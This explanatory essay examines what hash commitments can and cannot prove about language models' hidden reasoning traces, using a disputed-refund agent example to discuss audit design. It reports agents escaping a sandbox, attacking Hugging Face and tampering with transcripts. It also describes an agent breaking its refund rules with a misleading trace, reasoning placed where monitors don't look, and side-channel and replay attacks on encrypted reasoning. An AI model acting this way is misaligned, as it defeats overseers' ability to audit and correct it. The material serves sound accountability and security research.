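# What hash commitments can prove about a language model's hidden reasoning

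## What a hash commitment to hidden reasoning is for

A hash commitment is a cryptographic method for fixing a text now and revealing it later. The person who holds the text computes a short value from it, publishes the value and keeps the text private. When they reveal the text, anyone can check it against the published value. Researchers and software makers have recently begun applying the method to the text a language model writes before it answers, which the large commercial providers do not show in full.

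### Reasoning models and their hidden traces

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early one, o1, which the company had trained to try different approaches, notice its mistakes and break hard steps into easier ones. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

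The working text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the trace as the place where the model restates the question, tests ideas and drops the ones that fail. On several current Claude models, a deployer (a business that builds its own service on the model) cannot turn reasoning off, although the model may skip it for a simple request. The model's response has a reasoning block before the answer, but no setting makes Anthropic return the raw trace. The deployer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the trace that Anthropic's servers can decrypt.

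Providers, the companies that run the models, have several motives for hiding reasoning traces. When OpenAI hid the traces of o1, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, such as manipulation of the user. A trace is useful for monitoring only if the model writes it freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to keep its traces within company policy. Without that training, however, a trace may contain things that the company does not want users to read. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the traces, and he objected, as a developer, to the loss of transparency.

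Some evidence supports the worry about rivals, though most of it comes from the companies that are worried. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google described attempts to extract from their own models in the same month. Hiding the trace is only a partial defence, because Anthropic also describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training material without access to the original trace.

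Deployers also have reasons to keep reasoning traces private. OpenAI has released the gpt-oss models for others to run, and whoever runs them can read the raw trace. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells deployers not to show it to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the rules in the deployer's own instructions. A trace can also contain personal data. A customer-service agent's trace, for example, will often repeat the customer's name, order and complaint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a kind of flight recorder for AI agents, and recommends that personal data, trade secrets and raw transcripts generally stay in storage the organisation controls, with only hashes or similar values leaving it.

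Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, add two engineering motives for hiding reasoning traces. Raw traces are long and full of false starts, and a provider that hides them can change its models and tools without disrupting anyone's software. Their working assumption is that providers will not fully expose their hidden operations, or will do so only with protection against copying. If that is right, any scheme that uses a trace to hold someone accountable has to work while the trace stays private.

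### Why someone may need the trace later

The simplest case is a disputed decision. A model turns down an insurance claim or closes a complaint, and the person affected wants to know why. Months may pass before the question reaches a court or an ombudsman, and by then the company that holds the reasoning trace has a reason to wish it were different.

After an incident, investigators need records that nobody has altered. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brömme's account of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators also found that agents had tried to spoof, edit or delete transcript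 evidence, with limited success in faking records of tool use. The threat to the record therefore came from the systems under study while they were running, rather than from a company altering its files, which is the usual worry. Brömme concludes that evidence about what agents did should not rest only on records that the agents can reach.

Providers also charge for each token (a fragment of a word) of the reasoning trace, whether or not they show it. Sun and colleagues measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token on four then-current OpenAI models, so 96 to 98% of the output a deployer paid for was hidden. At the price they list for one of these models, o3 ($40 per million tokens), a 500-token answer would have cost two cents and the hidden reasoning behind it about fifty cents. Those are 2025 prices, but Anthropic still bills for the full trace when it returns none of the text, and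 warns that the billed token count will not match what the deployer can see.

### Hash, commitment and opening

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 hexadecimal characters whether the file contains one word or a whole novel. The same bytes always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash if the text is too long and varied to guess.

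These properties let a hash serve as a commitment, a value that someone publishes now to fix a text without showing it. To open the commitment later, the committer reveals the text, along with any secret random value that went into the hash, and others recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses *opening* more narrowly, for a short proof that reveals one entry of a committed list and leaves the other entries hidden.

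A hash commitment is like a letter left with a witness in a sealed envelope, which the witness cannot read and the sender cannot swap. Unlike the envelope, the hash does not contain the text, and nobody can recover a reasoning trace from it. The committer must therefore keep the trace, byte for byte, for as long as a dispute might arise. If the trace is lost, there is nothing to check against the hash, and if the committer refuses to reveal it, the hash provides no way to compel them.

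AI companies already use hash commitments for other secrets. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an Anthropic model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Over 99% of them were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without the details readers could not check the claim. The team therefore published 15 hashes of vulnerability reports and working exploits, and promised to release the documents once the affected developers had had time to fix the flaws, at most 135 days after each developer was told. In a footnote, they concede that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Anyone could rule out an empty file, because the hash of no data is a known value, but could not tell from a hash whether the file was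 gibberish. The public can't check the contents until the documents are released.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a different use for a commitment. In its example, an insurer decides claims with a model that it reveals to nobody, and passes an audit. The insurer commits to the model at the audit. Customers can then detect a later switch to another model, provided that each decision comes with a proof that the committed model produced it.

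### A disputed refund

The rest of the discussion uses one example. It draws on two published designs, the Agent Alignment Protocol and the Agent Integrity Protocol, which the founder of the company Mnemom announced in a February 2026 *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News. The post describes an agent that answers customer-support tickets under a machine-readable card of rules. The agent may read tickets, draft replies and pass a case to a human, but it may not look at payment data, change account settings or issue refunds. A second model, the analyser, reads the agent's reasoning and returns one of three verdicts. According to the project's own description, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, "clear" lets the agent carry on, "review_needed" triggers a warning or a pause, and "boundary_violation" blocks it. The software then files a record with the verdict, a confidence score,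 a list of concerns and a SHA-256 hash of the reasoning.

Suppose a retailer runs such an agent on a provider's model. A customer writes in about a faulty purchase. The agent, which has no authority to issue refunds, refunds part of the price and closes the ticket. The record for that step shows the verdict "clear", no concerns, and a hash. Six months later the customer disputes the refund, saying that it was too small and that the agent should have passed the case to a person. The retailer replies that its monitoring system found nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. An outside auditor whom both sides accept has to assess that reply.

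The provider wants to keep its traces from competitors. The retailer, as the deployer, wants to show that it supervised its agent, and would welcome an innocent-looking trace. The customer wants to know why the agent did what it did, but has no access to anything. The auditor wants to avoid relying on anyone's word, while seeing no more of other people's secrets than the case requires. Writers differ on how much dishonesty the record must withstand. Sun and colleagues picture a provider that is tempted to pad the bill or substitute a cheaper model, more for profit than out of malice. Luck and colleagues assume one that plans in advance to deceive the auditor, and such a provider may defeat a record that would hold up against the first kind.

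### Five claims that a record might support

When the retailer cites its record, it makes several claims, and each can be false while others are true.

1. The text is unchanged since a certain date. This is false if the retailer rewrote the trace after the complaint came in.
2. The provider's system returned the text. This is false if the retailer's own software, or an intruder in it, composed a harmless trace and hashed that.
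3. The model generated the text and used it as context for the answer. This is false if the provider returned a summary, filler or the output of some other model.
4. The analyser read the text. This is false if the analyser received a shortened trace, or the trace of another ticket, and the software attached the verdict to this hash.
5. The text reflects what caused the answer. This is false if the agent gave way because the customer threatened a bad review, and then wrote a trace about fairness to loyal customers.

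Suppose the auditor opens the commitment, the hash matches, and the trace reads, "The rules forbid refunds, but the customer is upset, so a small one will settle it." The retailer has proved that it did not alter the text, but its defence fails because no competent analyser should have cleared that reasoning. The analyser either misjudged the trace or never read it, and the hash cannot show which. If the trace instead contains nothing about refunds, the verdict is understandable, and the open questions are whether this trace led to the refund and whether it gives the real reason.

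A hash by itself supports only the claim that the text has not changed. Brömme similarly writes that a matching hash is evidence that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time, but does not prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised it, or whether it is true. He points out that a compromised logging system could suppress the real communication and commit to a benign substitute, and every later check would succeed.

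People risk reading more into the mathematics than it proves. Luck and colleagues demonstrate this for a related use of cryptography, proofs that a hidden model meets some standard. They built a model that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy on the auditor's data, then scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proof was cryptographically sound, but it covered only the audit data. They judged six of the nine published certification schemes they examined to be at least partly open to such attacks. Concluding from a matching hash that the reasoning was clear is the same mistake in a simpler setting.

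A hash does not record when it was made, so on its own it cannot prove even that the text has been unchanged since a given date. If the only copy of the hash is in the retailer's own database, the retailer could have written a new trace last week, hashed it and entered a date from six months ago. To rule this out, someone outside the retailer's control must have held the hash for those six months. Brömme similarly argues that a log an organisation keeps for itself may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

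A hash with a date the auditor can trust lets the auditor detect later changes to the trace. The retailer is most tempted to alter a trace after the complaint, when it knows which of its many tickets matters and what the trace should have contained. If the hash was fixed on the day of the refund, a forger would have had to act before knowing either. The hash gives much less protection against someone who routinely falsifies every trace, or against an agent that tampers with its own transcript just before the software computes the hash.

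## Which text gets hashed

The retailer's software can only hash text it has, and with a commercial model it does not have the raw reasoning trace. The text it does have depends on the provider, the model and the settings in its requests. An auditor therefore has to find out which text was hashed before interpreting a match.

### What the providers send

Claude's reasoning block has one field for the readable summary and another, called "signature", for the encrypted copy of the trace. The model that did the reasoning never sees the summary. Anthropic returns the summary by default on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. On newer ones, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the readable field is empty unless the deployer asks for the summary.

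Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves a log of each session. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in his own logs and finding a 600-character signature and no text. He advises readers to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace to customers, and an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the full traces of Claude 4 models to contact sales. Anthropic's current page on thinking does not mention that option, although McCanna still describes an enterprise agreement as the way to get the full text. A large retailer may be able to negotiate for it.

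An agent that uses tools can produce several reasoning blocks for one ticket, such as one about the complaint before it looks up the order and another about what it found before it issues the refund. Recent Claude models also write progress updates, which are short notes for the person watching the agent, each in its own reasoning block. When the deployer has summaries turned on, its software cannot distinguish these updates from reasoning. If a response runs out of room soon after a tool call, the last block may contain only the sentence "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished." A hash of that block commits the deployer only to a stock sentence, and the next response interrupted this way will produce the same hash.

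Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety and sends a different type of block that contains encrypted data instead of readable text. Software that collects only the ordinary reasoning blocks will drop these encrypted blocks without warning.

According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation written for GPT-5.5, a deployer gets a summary of the reasoning only by asking for one, and the encrypted trace only by naming that field in the request. Deployers need the encrypted trace when OpenAI stores nothing between requests, because they must then send the earlier reasoning back with each new message. A deployer who asks for neither still learns how many reasoning tokens the model used.

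Google attaches the encrypted material to the answer or tool call itself. Its *Thought Signatures* describes a thought signature as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. When a Gemini 3 model makes several tool calls at once, only the first carries a signature. When it makes no tool calls, the signature comes with the last part of the response. If the response arrives in pieces, that part may contain no text, so software that discards empty parts can lose the signature. The readable version of the reasoning is again a summary, as the sample code in Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking") shows.

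Google also documents two dummy values, one of them "skip_thought_signature_validator", that a deployer can put in the signature field to skip validation. They exist for conversations that began on another company's model and so have no Google signatures. A filled signature field in the retailer's records therefore does not by itself show that Google's servers produced anything.

Deployers can run open-weight models such as gpt-oss themselves, so the software can hash the raw trace. OpenAI notes that these models can call tools in the middle of the chain of thought, so the hash may also cover some of the agent's actions. But a retailer that runs the model on its own machines controls every step between the model and the hash, and no outside company can confirm what the model wrote.

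### A hash of a summary, or of nothing

Suppose again that the agent's raw trace admits that the rules forbid refunds and grants a small one anyway. A summariser might reduce this to "Weighed the refund policy against the customer's frustration and chose a partial refund." The summary is fair, but the auditor can't tell from it that the agent knew it was breaking a rule. Anthropic's claim that its summaries preserve the key ideas may well be true, but a dispute can still depend on a detail the summariser left out. An analyser that works from the retailer's copy, as in the Agent Integrity Protocol, would also have only the summary.

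In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the reasoning summary doesn't match the answer. The user asks for the capital of France. The summary describes a plan to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the model dropped the plan later in the trace or the summariser embellished it.

A second request to summarize the same trace may also give different wording, because OpenAI offers several levels of detail and a language model can describe a trace in many ways. A retailer that hashed one summary needs to keep that exact text, since a later summary would probably fail the check.

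The retailer may also have hashed an empty string, which always gives the same SHA-256 value, beginning e3b0c442. Every ticket will get this hash if the retailer's software hashes the readable field and leaves a current Claude model on its default setting. The record will look complete, with a verdict, a confidence score and 64 hexadecimal characters, but the auditor can recognise the value without seeing the hashed text.

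An empty reasoning field is harder to spot if the software hashes the whole reasoning block, including the field names and the signature, or mixes in a salt (a secret random value). Each ticket then gets a different hash even though the readable field is empty. The auditor finds out only when the retailer opens the commitment and the record matches its hash but contains no readable reasoning.

Token counts help explain an empty field. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a figure in each response that shows how many billed tokens were internal reasoning, and OpenAI reports a similar one. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. If the field is empty, a count of zero suggests that the model answered without reasoning, as Claude may do with a simple request, while a count of 1,024 means that the provider withheld the reasoning text. The count comes from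 the provider, but the retailer has little reason to leave it out of the record, and an auditor should ask for it.

### Who can open each version

The retailer can hash a summary or an encrypted copy. Only the provider can hash the raw trace of a commercial model.

| Text in the hash | Who can check the hash | Who can read the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The retailer and anyone it gives the summary to | The same people, in another model's words |
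| Encrypted copy | The retailer and anyone it gives the copy to | The provider |
| Raw trace of a commercial model | The provider and anyone it shows the trace to | The same people |
| Raw trace of an open-weight model | Whoever runs the model and anyone they show the trace to | The same people |

When the hash covers the encrypted copy, the retailer can store the complete trace without learning the provider's secrets, and cannot alter it later without changing the hash. But an auditor who checks the hash confirms only that the encrypted text is unchanged. To read the reasoning, the auditor needs the provider to decrypt it, and the provider may refuse or may have discarded the key.

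Even a willing provider may have trouble proving that it decrypted honestly. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would each accept an encrypted block of reasoning from one customer's account in a different customer's session. He inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all customers. A provider that does this cannot give the key to an auditor, because the key would also unlock every other customer's reasoning. It can only give the auditor some text and claim that the block contains it.

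Encryption also hides less than a hash does, because the length of an encrypted block shows roughly how much the model reasoned. Green used this to extract a secret byte that he had put in a model's instructions and told the model never to reveal. For each of the eight bits, he asked the model to do a short calculation if the bit was 0 and a long one if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. Over ten trials per bit, the block lengths for 0 and 1 were clearly different. A hash has a fixed length, so the retailer reveals less by publishing a hash of the encrypted copy than by publishing the copy itself.

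A provider could avoid most of these problems by hashing the raw trace and returning the hash with the response. The retailer would then hold a commitment to a text it cannot read, and the provider could later open the commitment for an auditor without handing over a key. The auditor would still have to trust that the provider hashed the real reasoning and not a substituted trace.

### Why an encrypted copy may not fix the text

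A fixed encrypted copy can decrypt to more than one text. With some standard encryption methods, someone who knows the keys can prepare a single encrypted message that decrypts to a different text under each of two keys, and both texts pass the built-in check for tampering.

AES-GCM, a widely used method of authenticated encryption, shows how this works. The key and a number used only once, the nonce, generate a stream of random-looking bytes, and the sender combines the stream with the text to get the ciphertext. The sender also computes a tag, a short value that lets the receiver detect changes. If the ciphertext consists of m blocks of 16 bytes, C₁ to Cₘ, and no other data needs protecting, the tag is

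T = C₁·Hᵐ⁺¹ + C₂·Hᵐ + … + Cₘ·H² + L·H + P

where L records the length, H comes from the key, and P comes from the key and the nonce. The sums and products follow the rules of a finite field, a number system in which ordinary algebra still works.

A second key gives different values, H′ and P′. The forger wants the same ciphertext to have the same tag under both keys, so they set the two tag formulas equal. They know every value except the ciphertext blocks, which they are free to choose. Choosing all the blocks but the last leaves a linear equation with one unknown, Cₘ, which they solve. They cannot control the contents of that 16-byte block.

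The forger has less control over the two texts. Any part of the ciphertext that decrypts to readable words under the first key decrypts to gibberish under the second, because the two keys generate unrelated streams. A forger can put the real trace in the first half and an innocent one in the second, so that each key produces one readable half and one half of junk. An auditor would notice the junk in the whole decrypted file, but might not if the provider's software showed only the parts it picked out. The trick is easier with file formats that have room for junk, such as images, than with plain text.

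The forger also has to prepare both texts before the ciphertext is fixed. After the customer complains, a provider that holds only an honestly made ciphertext would have to search for another key that passes the check. Each attempt has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing, and a key that passed would almost certainly decrypt the ciphertext to gibberish. The retailer cannot forge a text this way because it does not have the keys.

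Key-committing encryption prevents a forger from opening one ciphertext with two keys. In one version, the sender derives two values from the key, encrypts with the first and attaches the second to the ciphertext. The receiver checks the second value before decrypting. A forger would need two keys that give the same attached value, which means finding two inputs with the same hash. The provider could then open a commitment by revealing the key, as long as it used a separate key for each trace.

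Outsiders do not know which encryption methods the providers use. Green found that Claude's blocks contain 12-byte values that "hint at GCM or ChaCha". ChaCha here probably means ChaCha20-Poly1305, another standard method that does not commit to its key. His diagram of OpenAI's blocks, which he labels partly a guess, assumes a format called Fernet. A sample block in an OpenAI developer forum discussion, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, begins with "gAAAAAB", as current Fernet tokens do, which fits his guess. Fernet uses one key to encrypt and a separate key to detect tampering, so passing its tampering check does not establish which encryption key is correct. Either company may have added a key commitment that outsiders cannot see.

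### Matching an encrypted copy to its conversation

A dishonest retailer cannot forge an encrypted block, but it may be able to file a real one from a different ticket. Green showed that the providers accepted unmodified old blocks in new conversations. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the encrypted block to a new session on a different account, and the model produced the number without being asked. A retailer could likewise store a block from a harmless complaint about late delivery with the disputed refund. The hash would match, and the provider would recognise the block as its own.

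Green found no actual digital signature in Claude's blocks, despite the name "signature". Anyone, including an auditor, could use the signer's public key to check where a digitally signed block came from, but only Anthropic's servers can check these blocks.

Anthropic has since tied reasoning blocks more closely to their conversations, which its *Preserved thinking* describes as protection against distillation. The change applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to new accounts on several other recent models. If a deployer changes the instructions, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a later reasoning block, the check fails, and the request can return an error that the block "is bound to a different conversation".

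Anthropic designed this check for another purpose, but an auditor could use it by asking the retailer to resubmit the recorded conversation with its reasoning blocks and seeing whether Anthropic's servers accept them. The absence of an error would not prove that they had, because the servers silently drop blocks that come from an unrelated account or that the chosen model cannot read. Deployers can, however, request a list of dropped blocks with the reason for each. The test also works only if Anthropic keeps the relevant model and keys in service until the dispute, which may come many months later.

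Even a successful test would not prove the summary is genuine. If a deployer adds text to a block's empty readable field and sends the block back, the server ignores that text. Green also found that he could change everything in a Claude block except the encrypted fields. The retailer could therefore place its own summary next to a genuine encrypted copy and hash the two together, and only the provider could compare them.

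Auditors should also treat the encrypted copies as sensitive. Green could not extract reasoning that the models had been told to keep secret, but in August 2026 he added a note that European researchers had turned his idea into a working attack. A retailer that gives encrypted copies to outsiders should not assume they will stay unreadable.

### Reasoning outside the reasoning block

Text that looks like reasoning can also appear outside the reasoning block. In a 2026 forum post, *Did I Catch Claude Cheating?*, a developer building software to keep a signed record of prompts, reasoning and results reported that Claude's reasoning blocks held only a short preamble. More planning appeared in an ordinary text block with an empty signature field, just before a tool call. He also found six lines of comments in a program Claude had written, with phrases such as "Actually, looking at the JSON" and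 "Wait".

The developer suggested that Anthropic's software might be dropping signatures by mistake, or that Claude might have learned to put risky thoughts where nobody audits them. His evidence for the second explanation is thin. Both examples came from a single exchange, and the comments show Claude trying to work out why a signature check had failed. It had failed because the developer's own software was sending badly encoded data. However, he reported that Claude was ignoring one of his instructions at the time.

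There are more ordinary explanations. Anthropic documents signatures only for reasoning blocks, so a text block would not have one. In the developer's log, the same text block also has empty fields for reasoning and a tool identifier, which suggests that his program printed every possible field for every block. Visible text before a tool call is also normal. OpenAI says its models can produce it before and between stretches of reasoning. Programmers often write comments like the ones he found, and a model trained on their code will do the same.

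One reply suggested that Anthropic's summariser had shortened the reasoning, but the developer answered that the output was too short for that. A second version of the report, *Model reasoning appearing outside signed thinking blocks*, carries an automated rejection notice from the forum LessWrong, which does not accept posts written largely by a language model. Nobody seems to have reproduced the finding independently, though the notice does not show that the trace is false.

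The report is still useful to anyone designing a record, because the gap exists regardless of Claude's motive. If the refund agent writes "customer threatened a bad review, refunding to avoid it" as a comment in a program or a note attached to the refund, a hash of the reasoning block will not cover it. The retailer can avoid this by committing to the whole response, with every block and tool call in its original order, so that the auditor can look for reasons wherever the agent wrote them.

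### Proving that the text came from the provider's server

A hash of the whole response does not prove whether the provider sent it or the retailer invented it. An ordinary recording of the retailer's internet connection would not prove this either. Websites and APIs protect their traffic with a protocol called TLS, in which both sides share the same secret keys once connected. The retailer can use those keys to read the server's messages, but also to fabricate messages and claim that the server sent them.

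TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, closes this gap by splitting the retailer's side of the connection between the retailer, which acts as the prover, and an independent notary.

1. The two connect to the provider's server together. The server identifies itself with its usual certificate and needs no special software.
2. Each holds only a share of the secret keys. They encrypt and decrypt messages with multi-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The retailer sees the response, and the notary sees only encrypted traffic.
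3. The retailer commits to the text of the session, and the notary signs a statement that includes the commitment and the server's identity.
4. In a later dispute, the retailer reveals the response, or selected parts of it, and the auditor checks it against the signed statement.

The retailer never has the whole key during the session, so it cannot fabricate a message from the server. It can also keep parts of the session private, such as its API password and other customers' details.

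In the third step, the retailer commits to the encoded form of the text that the multi-party computation already uses. TLSNotary's *Commitments* explains that hashing the text itself inside the computation would take too many resources. The retailer then gathers its commitments into a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes with a single value at the top, to hide their number from the notary.

With such a proof, the retailer could show that a summary or an encrypted copy came from Anthropic's server on the day of the refund. It would have to set up the notary in advance, because nobody can notarise a session after it has ended. The auditor also has to trust that the notary did not collude with the retailer, because together the two hold the whole key and could forge a response. The proof identifies only the server at the other end of the connection. If the retailer buys Claude through a cloud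 company, that server may be the cloud company's, and the proof cannot show how the text reached it.

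## Sorting and encoding the inputs before hashing

The retailer has to turn its record into bytes before hashing it, and an auditor who opens the record six months later has to produce exactly the same bytes. If the same record can produce different bytes, an honest retailer may fail the check. A dishonest retailer can commit to one record and later reveal another if both produce the same bytes.

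### Equal records with unequal hashes

Much of the software that handles such records stores them as JSON, a text format that pairs names, called keys, with values. The record of the disputed refund might start out like this:

```
{ "verdict": "clear", "refund": 12.50,
  "customer": {"name": "Zo\u00eb", "id": 7}, "concerns": [] }
```

The order of keys and the spaces between items have no meaning in JSON, so a database may return the same record with "concerns" first and no spaces. It may also write 12.50 as 12.5, or replace the code \u00eb with the letter ë. Any one of these changes produces an unrelated hash.

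The retailer could avoid the problem by keeping the exact bytes it hashed, but this fails if someone loses the original file and rebuilds the record from a database. Many designs therefore use a canonical form, a single agreed way to write data as bytes. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON, called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It works as follows for the refund record.

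1. Read the record, and reject it if any object contains the same key twice.
2. Write each value in its fixed form. Here 12.50 becomes 12.5, and \u00eb becomes ë.
3. Sort the keys of every object, including the one inside "customer".
4. Leave out the spaces between items and encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

The result is one line:

```
{"concerns":[],"customer":{"id":7,"name":"Zoë"},"refund":12.5,"verdict":"clear"}
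```

The auditor can apply the same steps to any faithful copy of the record and get these bytes.

JCS leaves some differences in place. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, allows ë as one character or as an e followed by a combining mark, which look identical on screen but have different bytes. Unicode defines ways to convert between the two forms, called normalisation, but Rundgren and colleagues require software to leave the characters as they are. That suits a reasoning trace, where the hash should commit to the exact characters the model wrote, but the hash will no longer match if any program normalises the stored text.

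Large numbers cause a more serious problem, because JCS treats every number as a double-precision value, which holds only about 16 significant digits. Ticket number 9007199254740993 is rounded to 9007199254740992, so records that differ only in that last digit share a hash. *RFC 8785* recommends storing such numbers as strings. It also warns against relying on this number format for money, so the refund would be safer as the string "12.50".

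Dates can cause a similar problem, because some programs convert a date string to their own date format when they read it and then write "07:45:10Z" back as "07:45:10.000Z".

Software that only sorts keys may not follow JCS. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) describes a tool that preserves evidence from agents communicating through the Agent2Agent protocol. The tool sorts keys and removes spaces, but the paper does not claim that it implements all of JCS. The difference can matter even for a model setting of 1.0, which Python's standard JSON library writes as 1.0 and JCS writes as 1. The retailer's record should name the canonical form it uses so that the auditor does not have to guess.

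### Sorting values

JCS sorts keys but never changes the order of a list, so a record's designer has to decide separately whether the order of each list matters.

Suppose the retailer's card of rules declares three unranked values for the agent. One copy lists them as "honesty, privacy, fairness" and another as "privacy, fairness, honesty". The copies mean the same thing but have different hashes. If the software sorts the list before applying JCS, both lists become "fairness, honesty, privacy" and the hashes match.

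Suppose the card ranks two values, and the agent must follow the earlier one when they conflict. One version puts "follow the refund policy" before "keep the customer happy", and the other reverses them. Sorting the values alphabetically before hashing gives the same list for both, so the retailer could commit to the card that puts policy first and, after the complaint, open the commitment with the card that puts the customer first, which would help excuse the refund.

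Sorting the messages of a conversation also discards their order, which can affect their meaning. A customer who writes "Please refund me" and then "Cancel that" wants something different from one who writes the same messages in reverse. Sorting the messages alphabetically puts "Cancel that" first in both conversations, which makes them identical.

A designer can still sort records whose order matters if each one contains its place in the sequence. Alshammari and colleagues sort records by identifier within each category so that anyone can rebuild the same overall hash. The hashed content includes timestamps and sequence numbers, which preserve the order of events. A second hash covers the whole file, including the order of its lists.

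The order of items in a prompt can affect a language model's output, even if the list is meant to be unordered. A hash of the sorted values shows which values the card contained, but not the order in which the analyser received them. The retailer can therefore either give the analyser the sorted list or commit separately to the exact prompt.

### How careless joining breaks binding

Some software skips JSON and joins the fields end to end before hashing them, which can give different records the same hash. If the retailer joined a ticket number to a refund amount this way, ticket 104 with a refund of 25 and ticket 10 with a refund of 425 would both become "10425". The retailer could then open one commitment to either record without finding any weakness in SHA-256.

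Joining the fields "ab" and "c" produces the same string as joining "a" and "bc", so both pairs would have the same hash. Putting each field's length before it prevents this. The first pair becomes "2:ab1:c" and the second becomes "1:a2:bc". A reader takes the stated number of characters, then reads the next length, so the string can be divided in only one way. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) uses this approach in a prototype that issues signed receipts for decisions about AI requests. The prototype stores records as JSON but hashes a separate binary encoding, with a fixed field order and lengths that each take the same number of bytes.

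A delimiter, a character placed between fields, is simpler but fails if the fields can contain it. For example, joining "a|b" and "c" with a pipe gives the same string as joining "a" and "b|c" with a pipe.

Mnemom, the company behind the two protocols in the refund example, joins fields with pipes. Its founder, Garden, in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*, gives the string that the software hashes to link each record to the one before:

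prevHash|checkpointId|verdict|thinkingBlockHash|inputCommitment|timestamp

The hashes are hexadecimal, so they contain no pipes, and neither do the three possible verdicts or an ordinary timestamp. If the checkpoint identifier can't contain one either, every string has exactly five pipes and splits into six fields in only one way, so the join is safe.

Joining the fields with pipes would be unambiguous even if the identifier contained pipes, as long as no other field did. A reader could take the first field from the left and the last four from the right, leaving the identifier. The join would become ambiguous if a later version added a free-text reason beside the identifier, because identifier "7|late" with reason "fee" would give the same string as identifier "7" with reason "late|fee". The software should reject pipes in the fields, or use JSON or length prefixes, so that the encoding stays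 unambiguous whatever fields developers add later.

### Domain tags

Two kinds of record can also produce the same bytes, even when each has an unambiguous encoding. For example, "Small refunds are acceptable" could be a rule on the card or a line in the agent's trace. If the software hashes both as plain text, the hashes will be identical and can't show whether the sentence was a rule or reasoning.

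A domain tag, a fixed label added before hashing, separates the two. In *A2A-ForensicTrace* the formula is

D(t, z) = H(UTF8(t) ‖ 0x00 ‖ z)

where H is SHA-256, t is the tag, z is the encoded data, and ‖ means joining bytes end to end. The zero byte, 0x00, marks the end of the tag. As long as no tag contains a zero byte, a reader can always find the boundary, whatever the data contains. The tool uses one tag for records and another for the relationships between them, so a record cannot pass for a relationship even if the encoded data happens to match.

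Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, applies the same idea in a tool that records permission decisions for coding agents:

commitment = SHA-256(tag ‖ key-sorted JSON)

Each tag ends in a newline, which serves the same purpose as the zero byte. The tag for an agent's action is "catp:action:v1", and the tag for a policy is "catp:policy:v1". The version number keeps a future format from being confused with the current one.

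A system can leave out tags without being immediately vulnerable. The security firm Zellic examined Brevis, which proves statements about blockchain data, and found that it hashed receipts, storage entries and transactions without tags. According to Zellic's *No domain separation for commitments*, no attack was possible because the three types took up 8, 3 and 4 units of data and so could not match. Zellic still called this protection brittle, since a format change could remove it, and recommended tags.

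If software discards a distinction before hashing, neither tags nor canonical JSON can restore it. Zhou tested this with a command that prints text, giving it the single argument "a b" in one version and the two arguments "a" and "b" in the other. Run directly, the first version printed "a b" and the second printed "ab". But the part of the tool that handles OpenAI's Codex joined the arguments with spaces before hashing, so both commands received the same commitment. Zhou made up these inputs for the test and did not demonstrate an attack on a running agent. The retailer should therefore hash the structured tool call as it arrived, before any program turns it into a line of text.

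### One hash or several

An analysis depends on the trace, the agent's rules, some of the conversation and the analyser's own instructions. An input commitment covers all of them, so the retailer cannot keep the trace and replace the rules without detection.

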